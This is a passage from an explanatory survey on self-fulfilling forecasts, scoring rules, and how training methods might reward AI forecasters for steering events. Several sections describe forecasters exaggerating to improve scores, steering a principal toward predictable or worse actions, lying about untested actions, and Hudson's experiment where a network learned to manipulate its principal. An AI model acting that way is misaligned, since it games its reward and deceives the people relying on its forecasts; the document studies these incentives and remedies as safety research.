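Evidential and causal theories disagree when a credence is evidence of an outcome but doesn't cause it. Suppose the ten children made their decisions yesterday, after correctly predicting what Emily would believe today. Denying that there is a child in front of her is still good evidence that the others will come out, so an evidential believer still accepts that false belief in order to be more accurate about the others. But her belief can't change what the children have already decided. A causal believer would lose a point of accuracy on the first child and expect no gain on the others,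 so she believes the child is there.

The causal version thus avoids the bribe in this variant but not in Imps itself. Most people think Emily would be irrational to deny what she can plainly see, no matter how much more accurate it made her other beliefs. Opinions about Leap are more divided. Greaves was inclined to favour certainty, because it guarantees a perfect score, but also to accept any credence, because each would match Bob's chance of success.

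In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr argues that both theories are wrong about cases like Leap. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Suppose that before the lesson, your credence in success, conditional on such a claim being true, was 50%. *Conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then requires a credence of 50% now. That credence has an expected score of −0.25, but you could expect a perfect score by becoming certain of success or certain of failure. So someone who maximises expected accuracy in the usual causal or evidential sense must break the rule.

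This was awkward because philosophers had offered proofs that conditionalization always maximises expected accuracy. According to Carr, the proofs use a different quantity. They evaluate all credences using the same probabilities, without accounting for how adopting another credence would change those probabilities. If your chance of success stays at 50%, a credence of 100% has an expected score of −0.5, and 50% is the best credence after all.

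### Incoherent credences

Michael Caie, also writing in 2013, kept accuracy as the goal and accepted what follows. His cases include sentences about a person's own credence in them, such as "My credence in this sentence is below 50%." A credence below 50% is too low because it makes the sentence true, and a credence of 50% or more is too high because it makes the sentence false. Like the Covid forecast with a threshold, the sentence has no fixed point.

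Konek and Levinstein describe a more ordinary version. Alice's boss is now certain to promote her if her credence in the promotion is below 50%, and certain not to if it is 50% or higher. *Coherent* credences obey the laws of probability, so Alice's credences in getting and not getting the promotion must add up to 100%. Her best coherent option is 50% for each, which scores −0.5 in total. But if she kept 50% for getting the promotion and raised her credence in not getting it to 100%, her boss would still not promote her, and she would score −0.25.

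Carr reports that Caie concluded from such cases that incoherent credences can be rational. The drawback is obvious in Alice's example, where she is certain that she won't get the promotion yet considers it as likely as not that she will.

The conclusion also conflicts with one of the field's founding results. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved, for a range of accuracy measures, that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however the world turns out. In Alice's case, one such pair is 25% that she'll be promoted and 75% that she won't be. These credences score −0.125 instead of −0.25 if she doesn't get the promotion, and −1.125 instead of −1.25 if she does. But if she adopted them, her boss would promote her, and her score would fall from −0.25 to −1.125. Joyce's comparison holds the outcome fixed, so it leaves out this effect of her credences,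 which Caie's includes.

Carr draws the opposite conclusion to Caie's. She would keep coherence and conditionalization, and so prefers the comparisons that hold the world fixed. But she thinks these comparisons have lost their original justification. "Believe whatever will make you most accurate" was an attractive principle because following it was a way to pursue the truth. A rule that ignores some of the ways a belief affects its own accuracy needs another defence, and Carr regards it as "uninterpreted formalism" until someone provides one.

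### Matching the belief to the world

Konek and Levinstein try to provide that defence. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they change the world to fit what we want, and beliefs are good if they fit the world as it is.

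So they separate adopting a credence from having it. Adopting one is good if it causes accuracy, and they accept that someone who cared only about accuracy should take Emily's bribe if she could. But they consider this a practical judgment, like judging that you would be happier if you believed your partner was faithful. If epistemic rationality were a matter of causing accurate beliefs, people could also be epistemically irrational for not building the Large Hadron Collider or not reading their sister's diary.

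This goes further than Joyce's own general theory of decision, with which Konek and Levinstein compare it. In that theory, people evaluate each act by supposing that they perform it, and evidential and causal theorists differ only over the kind of supposition. The theory can therefore handle acts that affect the probabilities, which Leonard Savage's older theory could not. But if we use its causal version to choose credences, we still count the accuracy that a credence brings about, and Emily still takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein would instead evaluate states of belief in Savage's way, from the person's present view of the world.

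On their account, a person is irrational if their evidence should lead them to consider some other credence more accurate than their own. That evidence includes what they believe and how the belief affects the event. If Alice's credence in Promotion is 80%, she knows that her chance is 20% and should wish she had that credence instead. If her credence is 20%, she should wish it were 80%. A credence of 50% is the only one that gives her no reason to prefer another. Bob is rational at any credence, and Emily must believe that the child is there and give the other ten 50% each. In all three cases, the rational credences are exactly the fixed points.

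The account rescues common sense about Imps, but it has several costs:

- Emily knowingly gives up accuracy, with an expected score of −2.5 when she could have had −1. Konek and Levinstein compare her to someone choosing a present. You could give your partner socks and a pill that makes her want socks, but a good giver finds out what she already wants.
- Alice has no rational credence if her boss has a sharp threshold at 50%. They accept this, and argue that practical choices can be equally hopeless. For example, a machine might read your preferences and always pay more for the option you don't prefer.
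- Bob gets no help in choosing between certain success and certain failure. If he can choose what to believe, he has an excellent practical reason to choose success, but it has nothing to do with accuracy.

If Emily has already convinced herself that no child is there, that belief is perfectly accurate when judged by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to judge accuracy by the chances she knows instead. They acknowledge that this rule doesn't cover every case, since a different bribe could reward false beliefs about the chances themselves.

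Whether they have answered Carr depends on the phrase "in the right way". They say coherence and conditionalization are good means to accuracy if people achieve it in the right way, by fitting their beliefs to the world. This gives the formalism a meaning, and Anscombe's detective makes it plausible. But someone who wants only to be accurate, by whatever means, still has no reason to follow the rule. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule is in that position, because the payment is the same however the forecast came to be accurate.

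### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues turn the same distinction into a two-player game. A forecaster chooses a forecast p, and a second player, here called the oddsmaker, chooses a probability q for the event. The forecaster's payoff is S(p, q), so the forecaster does best by matching q. The oddsmaker's payoff is S(q, f(p)), so the oddsmaker does best by matching f(p), the true probability after the forecast.

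Suppose the forecaster and the oddsmaker choose at the same time. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Under a strictly proper score, this requires p = q and q = f(p), so p must be a fixed point. In the analyst's case, both players choose 70%. If the forecaster tried 85%, the oddsmaker's best reply would be 74.5%, and the forecaster would then want to move to 74.5%.

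In Leap, any number is an equilibrium if both players choose it. In Promotion, the only equilibrium is 50%, but players who started at 80% and took turns replying would alternate between 80% and 20% forever. With the boss's sharp threshold, there is no equilibrium.

The result changes if the oddsmaker sees the forecast before replying, a version that Oesterheld and colleagues credit to Perdomo and colleagues. The forecaster knows that the oddsmaker will reply to any p with f(p), and therefore chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)). The analyst now chooses 85%, and Bob chooses 0 or 100%. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so the dishonesty comes entirely from being able to influence the oddsmaker's choice.

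An evidential forecaster reasons like the player who moves first, because each possible forecast is evidence about the probability that goes with it. If the forecast is correlated with the event but doesn't cause it, a causal forecaster takes the probability as given, like a player in the simultaneous game. Philosophers call a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best after someone has settled on it, and for this forecaster only fixed points are ratifiable. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a causal theory Greaves discusses, in which people deliberate until their choice is stable, would lead to the same forecasts.

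This correspondence offers less protection than it seems to, because most public forecasts affect events by causing people to act. When a newspaper's forecast of a bank run frightens depositors, causal and evidential forecasters both count that effect, and both would announce that a run is certain. To forecast honestly, the newspaper would have to treat the chance of a run as fixed while knowing that its forecast changes that chance. Whether an AI forecaster learns to do this depends on how it is trained.

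## Does training a model to predict teach it to steer events?

Training rewards a model for steering events only if the training method credits each forecast with the outcome it helped to cause. Other methods just compare how well different forecasts would have scored on the outcome that occurred.

### Two terms in the gradient

The gradient of the expected score, meaning the rate at which it rises as the forecast rises, consists of the two terms that balance at a best forecast:

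G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p) f′(p).

The first term corrects error by pushing the forecast towards f(p), and the second pushes it in whichever direction makes the better-scoring outcome more likely. For the analyst forecasting whether a company will raise money, f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7). Under the Brier score, the two terms are 0 and 0.12 at the honest forecast of 70%. At the best-scoring forecast of 85%, they are −0.21 and 0.21, so they cancel.

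Ordinary supervised training uses only the first term. The model outputs p, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. Training treats y as a fixed number, so the gradient of −(y − p)² is 2(y − p), which doesn't include the slope of f. If the model outputs 70%, the gradient is 0.6 when the company succeeds and −1.4 when it fails. Success has a 70% chance, so the average update is zero and the model stays at 70%.

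Oesterheld and colleagues write this objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)). The symbol ⊥ is a *stop-gradient*, which leaves the value of f(p) unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. No ordinary function does both, so ⊥ is best read as an instruction to the computer. Common machine-learning software has commands for it, such as "detach".

### Where repeated correction leads

The simplest training procedure is the repeated correction described earlier, which replaces p with f(p). Perdomo and colleagues call the general version for whole models repeated risk minimisation. Each gradient step, by contrast, moves the forecast only part of the way to f(p). In the table, the analyst starts at 50% and uses a step size of 0.25, which under the Brier score covers half the distance. The last column adds the influence term.

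| Step | Repeated retraining | Gradient steps, error term only | Gradient steps, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| Limit | 70% | 70% | 85% |

The two gradient procedures take the same first step because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. They then diverge, and the procedure with both terms moves past the honest forecast to 85%.

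Retraining converges to a fixed point from nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove for yes-or-no events that small enough gradient steps need only a slope below 1, so they can converge even when forecasts are strongly self-defeating. When the farmers' reaction made the price 150 − 1.5P, fully correcting the forecast each time made it swing ever more widely around $60. A forecaster who moves only a fifth of the way toward the resulting price each time goes from $62 to $61 to $60.50, and settles on $60.

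Older data can have a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the price forecaster publishes the average of the last two prices, the swings die out.

For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient steps starting near a fixed point converge to it if the strength of the forecast's influence there is below the ratio of the generator's smallest curvature to its largest. This ratio is 1 for the Brier score and lower for the logarithmic score when some outcomes are much more likely than others.

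When f has several fixed points, the one a model reaches depends largely on its starting forecast, as in the newspaper's case, and not on which scores best. Suppose the fixed points for a bank run were 40%, 60% and 90% instead, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.4)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A newspaper that starts by forecasting 50% finds that the chance of a run is 49.4%, corrects downwards, and ends near 40%. An honest forecast of 90% would score −0.09 instead of −0.24, but the error term depends only on the gap between p and f(p), so the better score does not move the forecast towards 90%. If a model updates after every outcome, its forecast also changes randomly, and these changes are larger when events are hard to predict, so they can move it away from 40% more easily than from 90%. Smaller update steps make this rarer.

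### Regret with the outcomes taken as given

The same distinction appears in online learning, where researchers judge a forecaster by its *regret*, the score it lost by not following the best available adviser. Oesterheld and colleagues let the adviser see each forecast p, and so work out f(p), but not the outcome. The best adviser reports f(p) and is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own announcements produced.

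Under the Brier score, the expected regret in each round is (p − f(p))². An analyst who announces 85% a thousand times has a total regret of about 11, and one who announces 70% has none. Regret is *sublinear* if its average per round tends to zero. For any strictly proper rule, this happens exactly when the average distance between p and f(p) tends to zero. The theorem assumes that scores have bounded variance and that f and the expected scores are continuous over the range of forecasts used. The forecasts don't have to converge, and may keep moving between fixed points.

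The result reverses if the adviser's forecasts are scored on the outcomes they would have caused. The analyst who announces 70% then has a regret of about 9 over a thousand rounds, because announcing 85% would have scored 0.009 better each time, while the analyst who announces 85% has no regret. So a guarantee of "no regret" can mean either honesty or successful steering, depending on how the adviser's forecasts are scored.

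### How the influence term returns

Reinforcement learning often estimates the gradient without differentiating the score. In the *policy-gradient* method, a model samples different reports, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. If each report is published and scored against the outcome that follows, reports of 85% average −0.201 and reports of 70% average −0.210. Training therefore shifts the model towards 85%, even if the model doesn't represent why 85% scores better.

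A model can also learn a table of the average score for each possible report and announce the report with the highest average. When the model trains on published forecasts, the entry for each report p converges to S(p, f(p)), and the model again picks 85%.

Selection can have the same effect even when every update contains only the error term. Suppose a company trains many models by supervised learning, publishes their forecasts on different cases, and keeps the models with the best live scores. This will favour models that happen to exaggerate in ways that improve their scores. A search over *hyperparameters*, the settings that control training, can also favour settings that produce such models.

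A model might also steer events if it compares possible reports before answering. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that engineers might build in such a search or training might produce it. A model trained only on historical data might then be deployed where it knows that its report can affect the outcome, and choose the report with the best expected score. Treutlein and Hudson give a reason to expect otherwise. Historical data can't reward steering, so a model may learn only to match its forecasts to its beliefs about the world. Such a model would resemble the forecaster in the simultaneous version of the oracle game. Whether a capable model would learn to report its beliefs or to search for the best-scoring report is an empirical question.

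### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests several of these routes in very small environments. It calls an incentive *hidden* if influencing events would improve a learner's performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't.

In the supervised test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best immediate forecast was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. A model could therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did so.

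The researchers then kept the same loss function but added *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed the test by giving up present accuracy, especially when replacements were frequent.

Their second test was a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's past self. Cooperating lowered the learner's reward by half a point in the current round but raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should have defected. Basic policy-gradient learners did, but population-based training again produced cooperation.

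This happened even when selection took place after every round, too soon to reward later gains directly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so has a higher reward. In support of this, they found that Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, failed in three of five runs without any population, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Ignoring future rewards was therefore not enough to keep the incentive hidden.

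One remedy, *context swapping*, moved learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This reduced failures in both tests to close to the level seen with ordinary training, although small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, where a model predicted which articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and what they saw also made them more or less loyal to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner. The extra change appeared only among models with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak predictors couldn't exploit the incentive. Users' reactions were built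 into the simulation, so it shows how selection can amplify such effects but doesn't measure their size on real platforms.

Hudson later ran a test closer to forecasting. A small neural network predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated principal used the predictions to choose among them. Hudson deliberately ran the gradient through the principal's choice, which put the influence term into training. The network became very accurate about the actions chosen, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit stopped growing. Removing the gradient through the choice reduced the learned manipulation. The experiment confirms that the influence term can teach steering when training includes it, but doesn't test whether steering would arise by accident.

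### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train many language models to forecast real events, usually with the Brier score as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions and added a reward for correct answers to the open-ended ones.

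Most of this work uses questions whose answers already exist. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search only an archive of articles available on each forecast date, and it did not see the outcome until it had answered. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters to keep out later information. The model's forecasts cannot change events that have already happened, so f is flat and the influence term is zero, whether training uses policy gradients, learned values or selection.

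The answers to resolved questions may already be in the model's pretraining data, as Xu et al. (2026) mention in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Open questions avoid this problem. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model 500 questions each evening, stores its forecasts, and scores them when the outcomes arrive the next day. The model can search the web but has no other way to act. One sample question is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which a stored forecast can't affect. Although the model trains on live events, it has little or no incentive to steer them as long as nobody acts on its forecasts.

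Other researchers train models on unresolved questions without waiting for the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded models for matching current market prices on 512 Polymarket questions. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), another language model graded the forecaster's work against a rubric. Neither reward depends on what happens, so neither encourages steering the event, though a model might learn to produce work that the grader scores highly whether or not it forecasts well.

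If developers published the forecasts, the details of the training algorithm would matter. Han and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers are scored against the same real outcome. Suppose the analyst is a model trained this way, it gives answers of 70% and 85%, and the developer publishes the 85%. Success then has a 74.5% chance. The 70% answer has an expected score of −0.192 and the 85% answer −0.201, so training favours 70%. If the developer publishes the 70% answer instead, the expected scores are −0.210 and −0.2325, and training again favours 70%. The published answer's influence on the outcome raises or lowers scores across the whole group, so it largely cancels out when the answers are compared.

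This protection can fail if the model is able to take actions. The model could make the event happen in one of its attempts, forecast it with confidence in the same attempt, and outscore the other attempts in the group. The protection also disappears if the developer generates only one answer per question and compares its score with a fixed baseline.

Knowing that a method is reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to tell whether training rewards a model for influencing events. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one reinforcement method whose average update is exactly half the ordinary Brier gradient, computed with the outcome held fixed. The table lists the main cases.

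| Training setup | Can a report change the outcome? | Does training reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | No | No |
| Open questions, unread forecasts | No | No |
| Published forecasts, supervised updates on recorded outcomes | Yes | No |
| Published forecasts, several answers compared on one outcome | Yes | Largely not |
| Published forecasts, each answer judged by its own outcome | Yes | Yes |
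| Selection of models by the live scores of their published forecasts | Yes | Yes |

Exaggerated forecasts alone don't show that a model is steering events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training on outcomes for too long can push forecasts towards 0 or 100%. Ye and colleagues analyse a different flaw in standard GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their spread, even though the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the model can't affect it, and its answers cluster closely around 70%. By their formula, with a large group, training then pulls the answers towards about 84%, and the target moves closer to 100% as the answers rise. The model becomes overconfident, much like the analyst, without influencing the event. Ye and colleagues leave out the division for this reason.

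No one has shown a real AI system steering events to improve its forecasting score. The demonstrations come from simulations whose designers built in the opportunity to steer, and the language models described here had little or no such opportunity during training. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a model that learns from forecasts people act on. It is also unknown whether a model trained on resolved questions would start to consider its influence on events once it had some. Proposals for consequence-invariant training are meant to prevent that change. To detect steering, researchers would need to compare how often events happen when a model's forecasts are published and when they are withheld.

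## Do forecasts conditional on our actions solve the problem?

In the earlier Covid example, no single forecast of a wave could be correct, because the government ordered social distancing whenever the forecast exceeded 50%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, an 80% chance of a wave if the government does nothing and 25% if it orders distancing. Publishing them may change what the government does, but it doesn't change the chance of a wave under either policy, so both forecasts remain correct.

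The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also makes conditional forecasts when it predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. According to Hudson, this should work because a forecast affects the event through people's reaction to it, so a forecaster who takes the reaction as given has no further effect to allow for. In practice, the listed actions have to capture all of the forecast's influence, and the forecaster still needs a reason to report honestly.

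### When the action separates the forecast from the event

Boeken and colleagues make the idea precise with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the Covid case, arrows run from the forecast to the government's decision and from the decision to the wave. Once we know the decision, also knowing the forecast doesn't help us predict the wave. The conditional probabilities are then *forecast-invariant*, meaning that the chance of the event given each action is the same whatever the forecast. Exactly one conditional forecast is therefore correct, and the forecaster doesn't have to search for a fixed point.

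Conditional forecasts solve the problem if the forecast affects the event only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the event. Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues covers the case where we know which arrows the causal graph contains but not how strong the effects are. If the action separates the forecast from the event in the graph, a correct conditional forecast exists however strong the effects are. If it doesn't, then for some strengths no correct conditional forecast exists.

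The condition can fail in a bank run. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run separately for the case where the regulator guarantees deposits and the case where it doesn't. An alarming forecast may frighten depositors whatever the regulator decides. The theory allows for several variables at once, so the newspaper could also condition on the depositors' reaction. But a run is itself a rush by depositors to withdraw their money, so a forecast conditional on that rush would be nearly useless.

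Describing an action too coarsely causes similar trouble. "Distancing" might mean a strict lockdown, with a 15% chance of a wave, or mild advice, with a 35% chance. Suppose the government imposes the lockdown if the forecast for distancing is above 20% and otherwise only gives advice. Any forecast above 20% leads to a 15% chance, and any other forecast leads to a 35% chance, so no forecast for "distancing" is correct. Separate forecasts for the lockdown and the advice would solve the problem, but the forecaster has to know that the distinction matters.

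Hidden factors are harder to notice. Suppose the government also sees confidential hospital data, which are alarming half of the time.

| Hospital data | Chance of a wave with distancing | Chance of a wave without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 40% | 95% |
| Reassuring | 10% | 65% |
| Average | 25% | 80% |

Distancing lowers the risk of a wave by 55 points whether or not the hospital data are alarming. The government orders it if the forecasts imply a reduction of at least 40 points, or if the data are alarming. If a forecaster announces 80% without distancing and 25% with it, the government always orders distancing, and a wave follows 25% of the time. If the forecaster instead announces 65% and 40%, the implied reduction is only 25 points, so the government orders distancing only when the data are alarming. A wave then follows 40% of the time with distancing and 65% without it, exactly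 as forecast. But these forecasts understate the benefit of distancing by 30 points, and the overall chance of a wave rises from 25% to 52.5%.

The government could avoid this by publishing the data or by asking for a separate forecast for each thing it might learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer take the second approach in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They ask the forecaster for a recommendation and a prediction for every piece of evidence the principal might privately observe.

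Forecast-invariance also simplifies training where it holds. The repeated corrections described earlier were necessary because each new forecast changed the correct forecast. Under forecast-invariance, fitting a model once to past actions and outcomes with a strictly proper score gives the correct conditional forecasts, provided there is enough data and the model is suitable. Boeken and colleagues prove this only for actions that people take. For example, if a government always orders distancing, there is no data on what happens without it.

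### A lie that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster influence over which forecast the principal will be able to check. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described a principal who has two possible actions and takes the one with the higher forecast of success. As in the example from Boeken above, action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 a 25% chance, so honesty leads her to action 1 and earns an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives action 1 a 20% chance and action 2 its true 25%, she takes action 2. The expected score rises to about −0.19, and her chance of success falls by half. (The original example used the logarithmic score, under which the lie raises the expected score from −0.693 to −0.562.)

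In the earlier example, the analyst who announced 85% could have been caught, because such forecasts came true only 74.5% of the time. Here the only false forecast is for an action the principal doesn't take. The forecasts she can check are perfectly calibrated, so even a longer record wouldn't help her detect the false one.

The Brier score rewards a forecaster for steering the principal to the worse action whenever the two actions' chances of success add up to less than 100%. Under the same condition, it also favoured withholding help from people with poor prospects. When the chances are 90% and 60%, there is no conflict, because the better action is also the more predictable one.

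No scoring rule can strictly incentivize honesty about every action if the principal always takes the action with the higher forecast. Suppose one forecaster believes that actions 1 and 2 have a 50% and 25% chance of success, and another believes the chances are 50% and 10%. Either honest report leads the principal to take action 1, which both forecasters think has a 50% chance of success, so each report has the same expected score for both of them. If the first forecaster strictly prefers their own honest report, the second forecaster also prefers that report, even though it misstates the second forecaster's beliefs.

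Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem concerns a more modest goal, in which the forecaster only has to lead the principal to the best action and forecast its outcome honestly. They prove that no *symmetric* score achieves this when the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do. To lead the principal to the best action, the forecaster must prefer a 75% chance of success to a 50% chance, and a 50% chance to a 25% chance. But a symmetric score gives honest forecasts of 75% and 25% the same expected score, and if it is strictly proper, it gives an honest forecast of 50% a lower one.

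Othman and Sandholm also showed that scores favouring success can work when there are two outcomes. One example is the earlier rule with the generator p², which adds a bonus for success to the Brier score. The forecaster then wants the principal to take the action most likely to succeed, and does best by forecasting that action's chance of success correctly. The forecaster can still misstate the chances of the rejected actions, as long as the stated chances stay below that of the chosen action.

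A principal who uses such a score has to specify which outcomes she wants. That is easy when the only outcomes are success and failure. But Hudson values symmetric scores because specifying preferences over all possible outcomes is a well-known difficulty in aligning AI systems with human values.

### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to supply the conditional forecasts. In a *decision market*, traders bet on the result of each possible action, and the principal takes the action with the best expected result according to the prices. The market for that action pays out as usual, and the organisers cancel all bets on the other actions. Hanson also proposed *futarchy*, a form of government based on such markets.

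Cancelling bets brings back the incentive to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Before the last trader arrives, the market puts the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is only one third and agrees with the market about wind. Each trader earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

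If the trader honestly lowers the solar forecast to one third, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 0.11 under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast, and loses nothing on the false claim about wind because the organisers cancel that market. The company ends up with a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

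This trader gains by steering the company towards the action on which the market's forecast was most wrong, since that forecast leaves the most to correct. The trader doesn't gain from an event being easy to predict, because the organisers score the previous forecast on the same outcome and subtract that score from the trader's, which cancels out the event's difficulty.

Even honest traders can mislead the principal, for the reason illustrated by the hospital data. A trader who bets on a wave under distancing will consider that the government tends to order distancing after seeing bad news. The price then reflects both the bad news that the decision reveals and the effect of distancing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection to futarchy with an example about a presidential election, and the blogger Dynomight developed it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. *Futarchy is parasitic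 on what it tries to govern* describes such markets as a form of evidential decision theory, because they select actions correlated with good results, whether or not the actions cause those results.

Hanson points out in his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Overcoming Bias), that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. If a lottery decides whether the government orders distancing, the decision carries no information about the hospital data. Random decisions are also the standard way to make traders honest, but having to make some decisions at random helps explain why *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using market-like mechanisms for real decisions a hard problem.

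### Randomising the decision

The forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example could lie safely because the principal would never try action 1. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) and the same group's longer 2014 paper analyse a principal who takes every action with positive probability, then divides the score by the probability of the action she took.

Suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25 on action 1 and −0.1875 on action 2. Dividing these by 0.9 and 0.1 exactly offsets how often each one counts, so the total expected score is

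0.9 × (−0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.1875/0.1) = −0.4375.

If the forecaster gives action 1 a 20% chance, the probabilities of the two actions swap, but they cancel again. The only effect on the expected score is the penalty for the false forecast, 0.3² = 0.09. The forecaster is effectively scored by two separate proper scores, one for each action, and can't gain by influencing the choice.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If students know which questions the assistant tends to grade, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by grading each question some of the time and giving more weight to those graded less often.

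For a market, they prove that strict incentives for honesty require the principal to give every action a positive probability, whatever the forecasts. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but every exception has forecasts arbitrarily close to it for which she must still give every action a positive probability. These probabilities can be as small as she likes, and she can choose them after seeing the forecasts, as long as the forecasters expect her to use this method.

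In the example, taking the worse action 10% of the time lowers her chance of success from 50% to 47.5%, and taking it 1% of the time lowers it only to 49.75%. A company choosing between two similar advertisements might accept that loss. But a hospital can't ethically give one patient in a hundred a treatment that the forecaster expects to be fatal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment to take such risks may not be credible, and once forecasters stop believing it, they lose the incentive to be honest.

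Lower probabilities also make scores more extreme and rarer. If the principal takes action 2 with a probability of 1%, a forecast of 25% for that action scores −56.25 when it is taken and succeeds. A forecast of 50% for action 1 scores about −0.25 when that action is taken, whether it succeeds or fails. Human forecasters might refuse such a gamble. Hudson notes that AI forecasters need arbitrarily large amounts of training data when the probabilities are arbitrarily small, because the model rarely sees the results of the unlikely actions.

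The principal must also know the probabilities, and people rarely know exactly how likely they were to choose differently. Boeken and colleagues point out that unbiased estimates of the weights would be enough, but it is unclear whether such estimates exist.

Running the method through ordinary trading raises a further difficulty, because the value of a bet depends on the probability of the action, which the principal settles only after trading ends. Chen and colleagues left this problem open, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) took it up in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite that paper when they note that a principal who randomises can run decision markets that closely resemble ordinary prediction markets.

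### Paying a share of the result

A principal who wants to take the best action every time can give the forecaster a stake in her success. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company offer a single expert a percentage of its profit and ask which investment to make. The expert then wants the company to choose well and no longer gains from making the result predictable.

A fixed percentage gives the expert no reason to reveal how good the investment is. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by selling the expert shares at a rising price. Suppose a share pays 1 if the recommended action succeeds, and the price starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 for every 0.01 shares bought. An expert who recommends an action with a 50% chance of success buys until the price reaches 0.50. The expert has then paid 0.125 for half a share worth 0.25 on average, an expected profit of 0.125. Recommending an action with a 25%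 chance would earn only about 0.031. The expert therefore recommends the better action, and the final price reveals its chance of success.

With two outcomes, this is the p² rule divided by two. Under the Brier score, a forecast below 50% works like a short position, which gains value when the action fails. The forecaster never holds a short position under the p² rule.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, technical exceptions aside, every rule that makes honest advice optimal in their setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's *utility*, a number that measures how good each outcome is for her. These rules can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected utility of the recommended action, but not to reveal anything else about its possible outcomes.

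To see why, suppose a company rates its results from 0 to 1. A risky project is equally likely to score 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, and a safe project is certain to score 0.45. The company wants to know the probabilities as well as the average, so it adds a payment for accuracy: 1 minus half the sum of the squared errors over the three possible results. An honest forecast earns 0.75 for the risky project and 1 for the safe one. Adding the average results brings the totals to 1.25 for the risky project and 1.45 for the safe one, so the expert recommends the safe project even though it is worse for the company.

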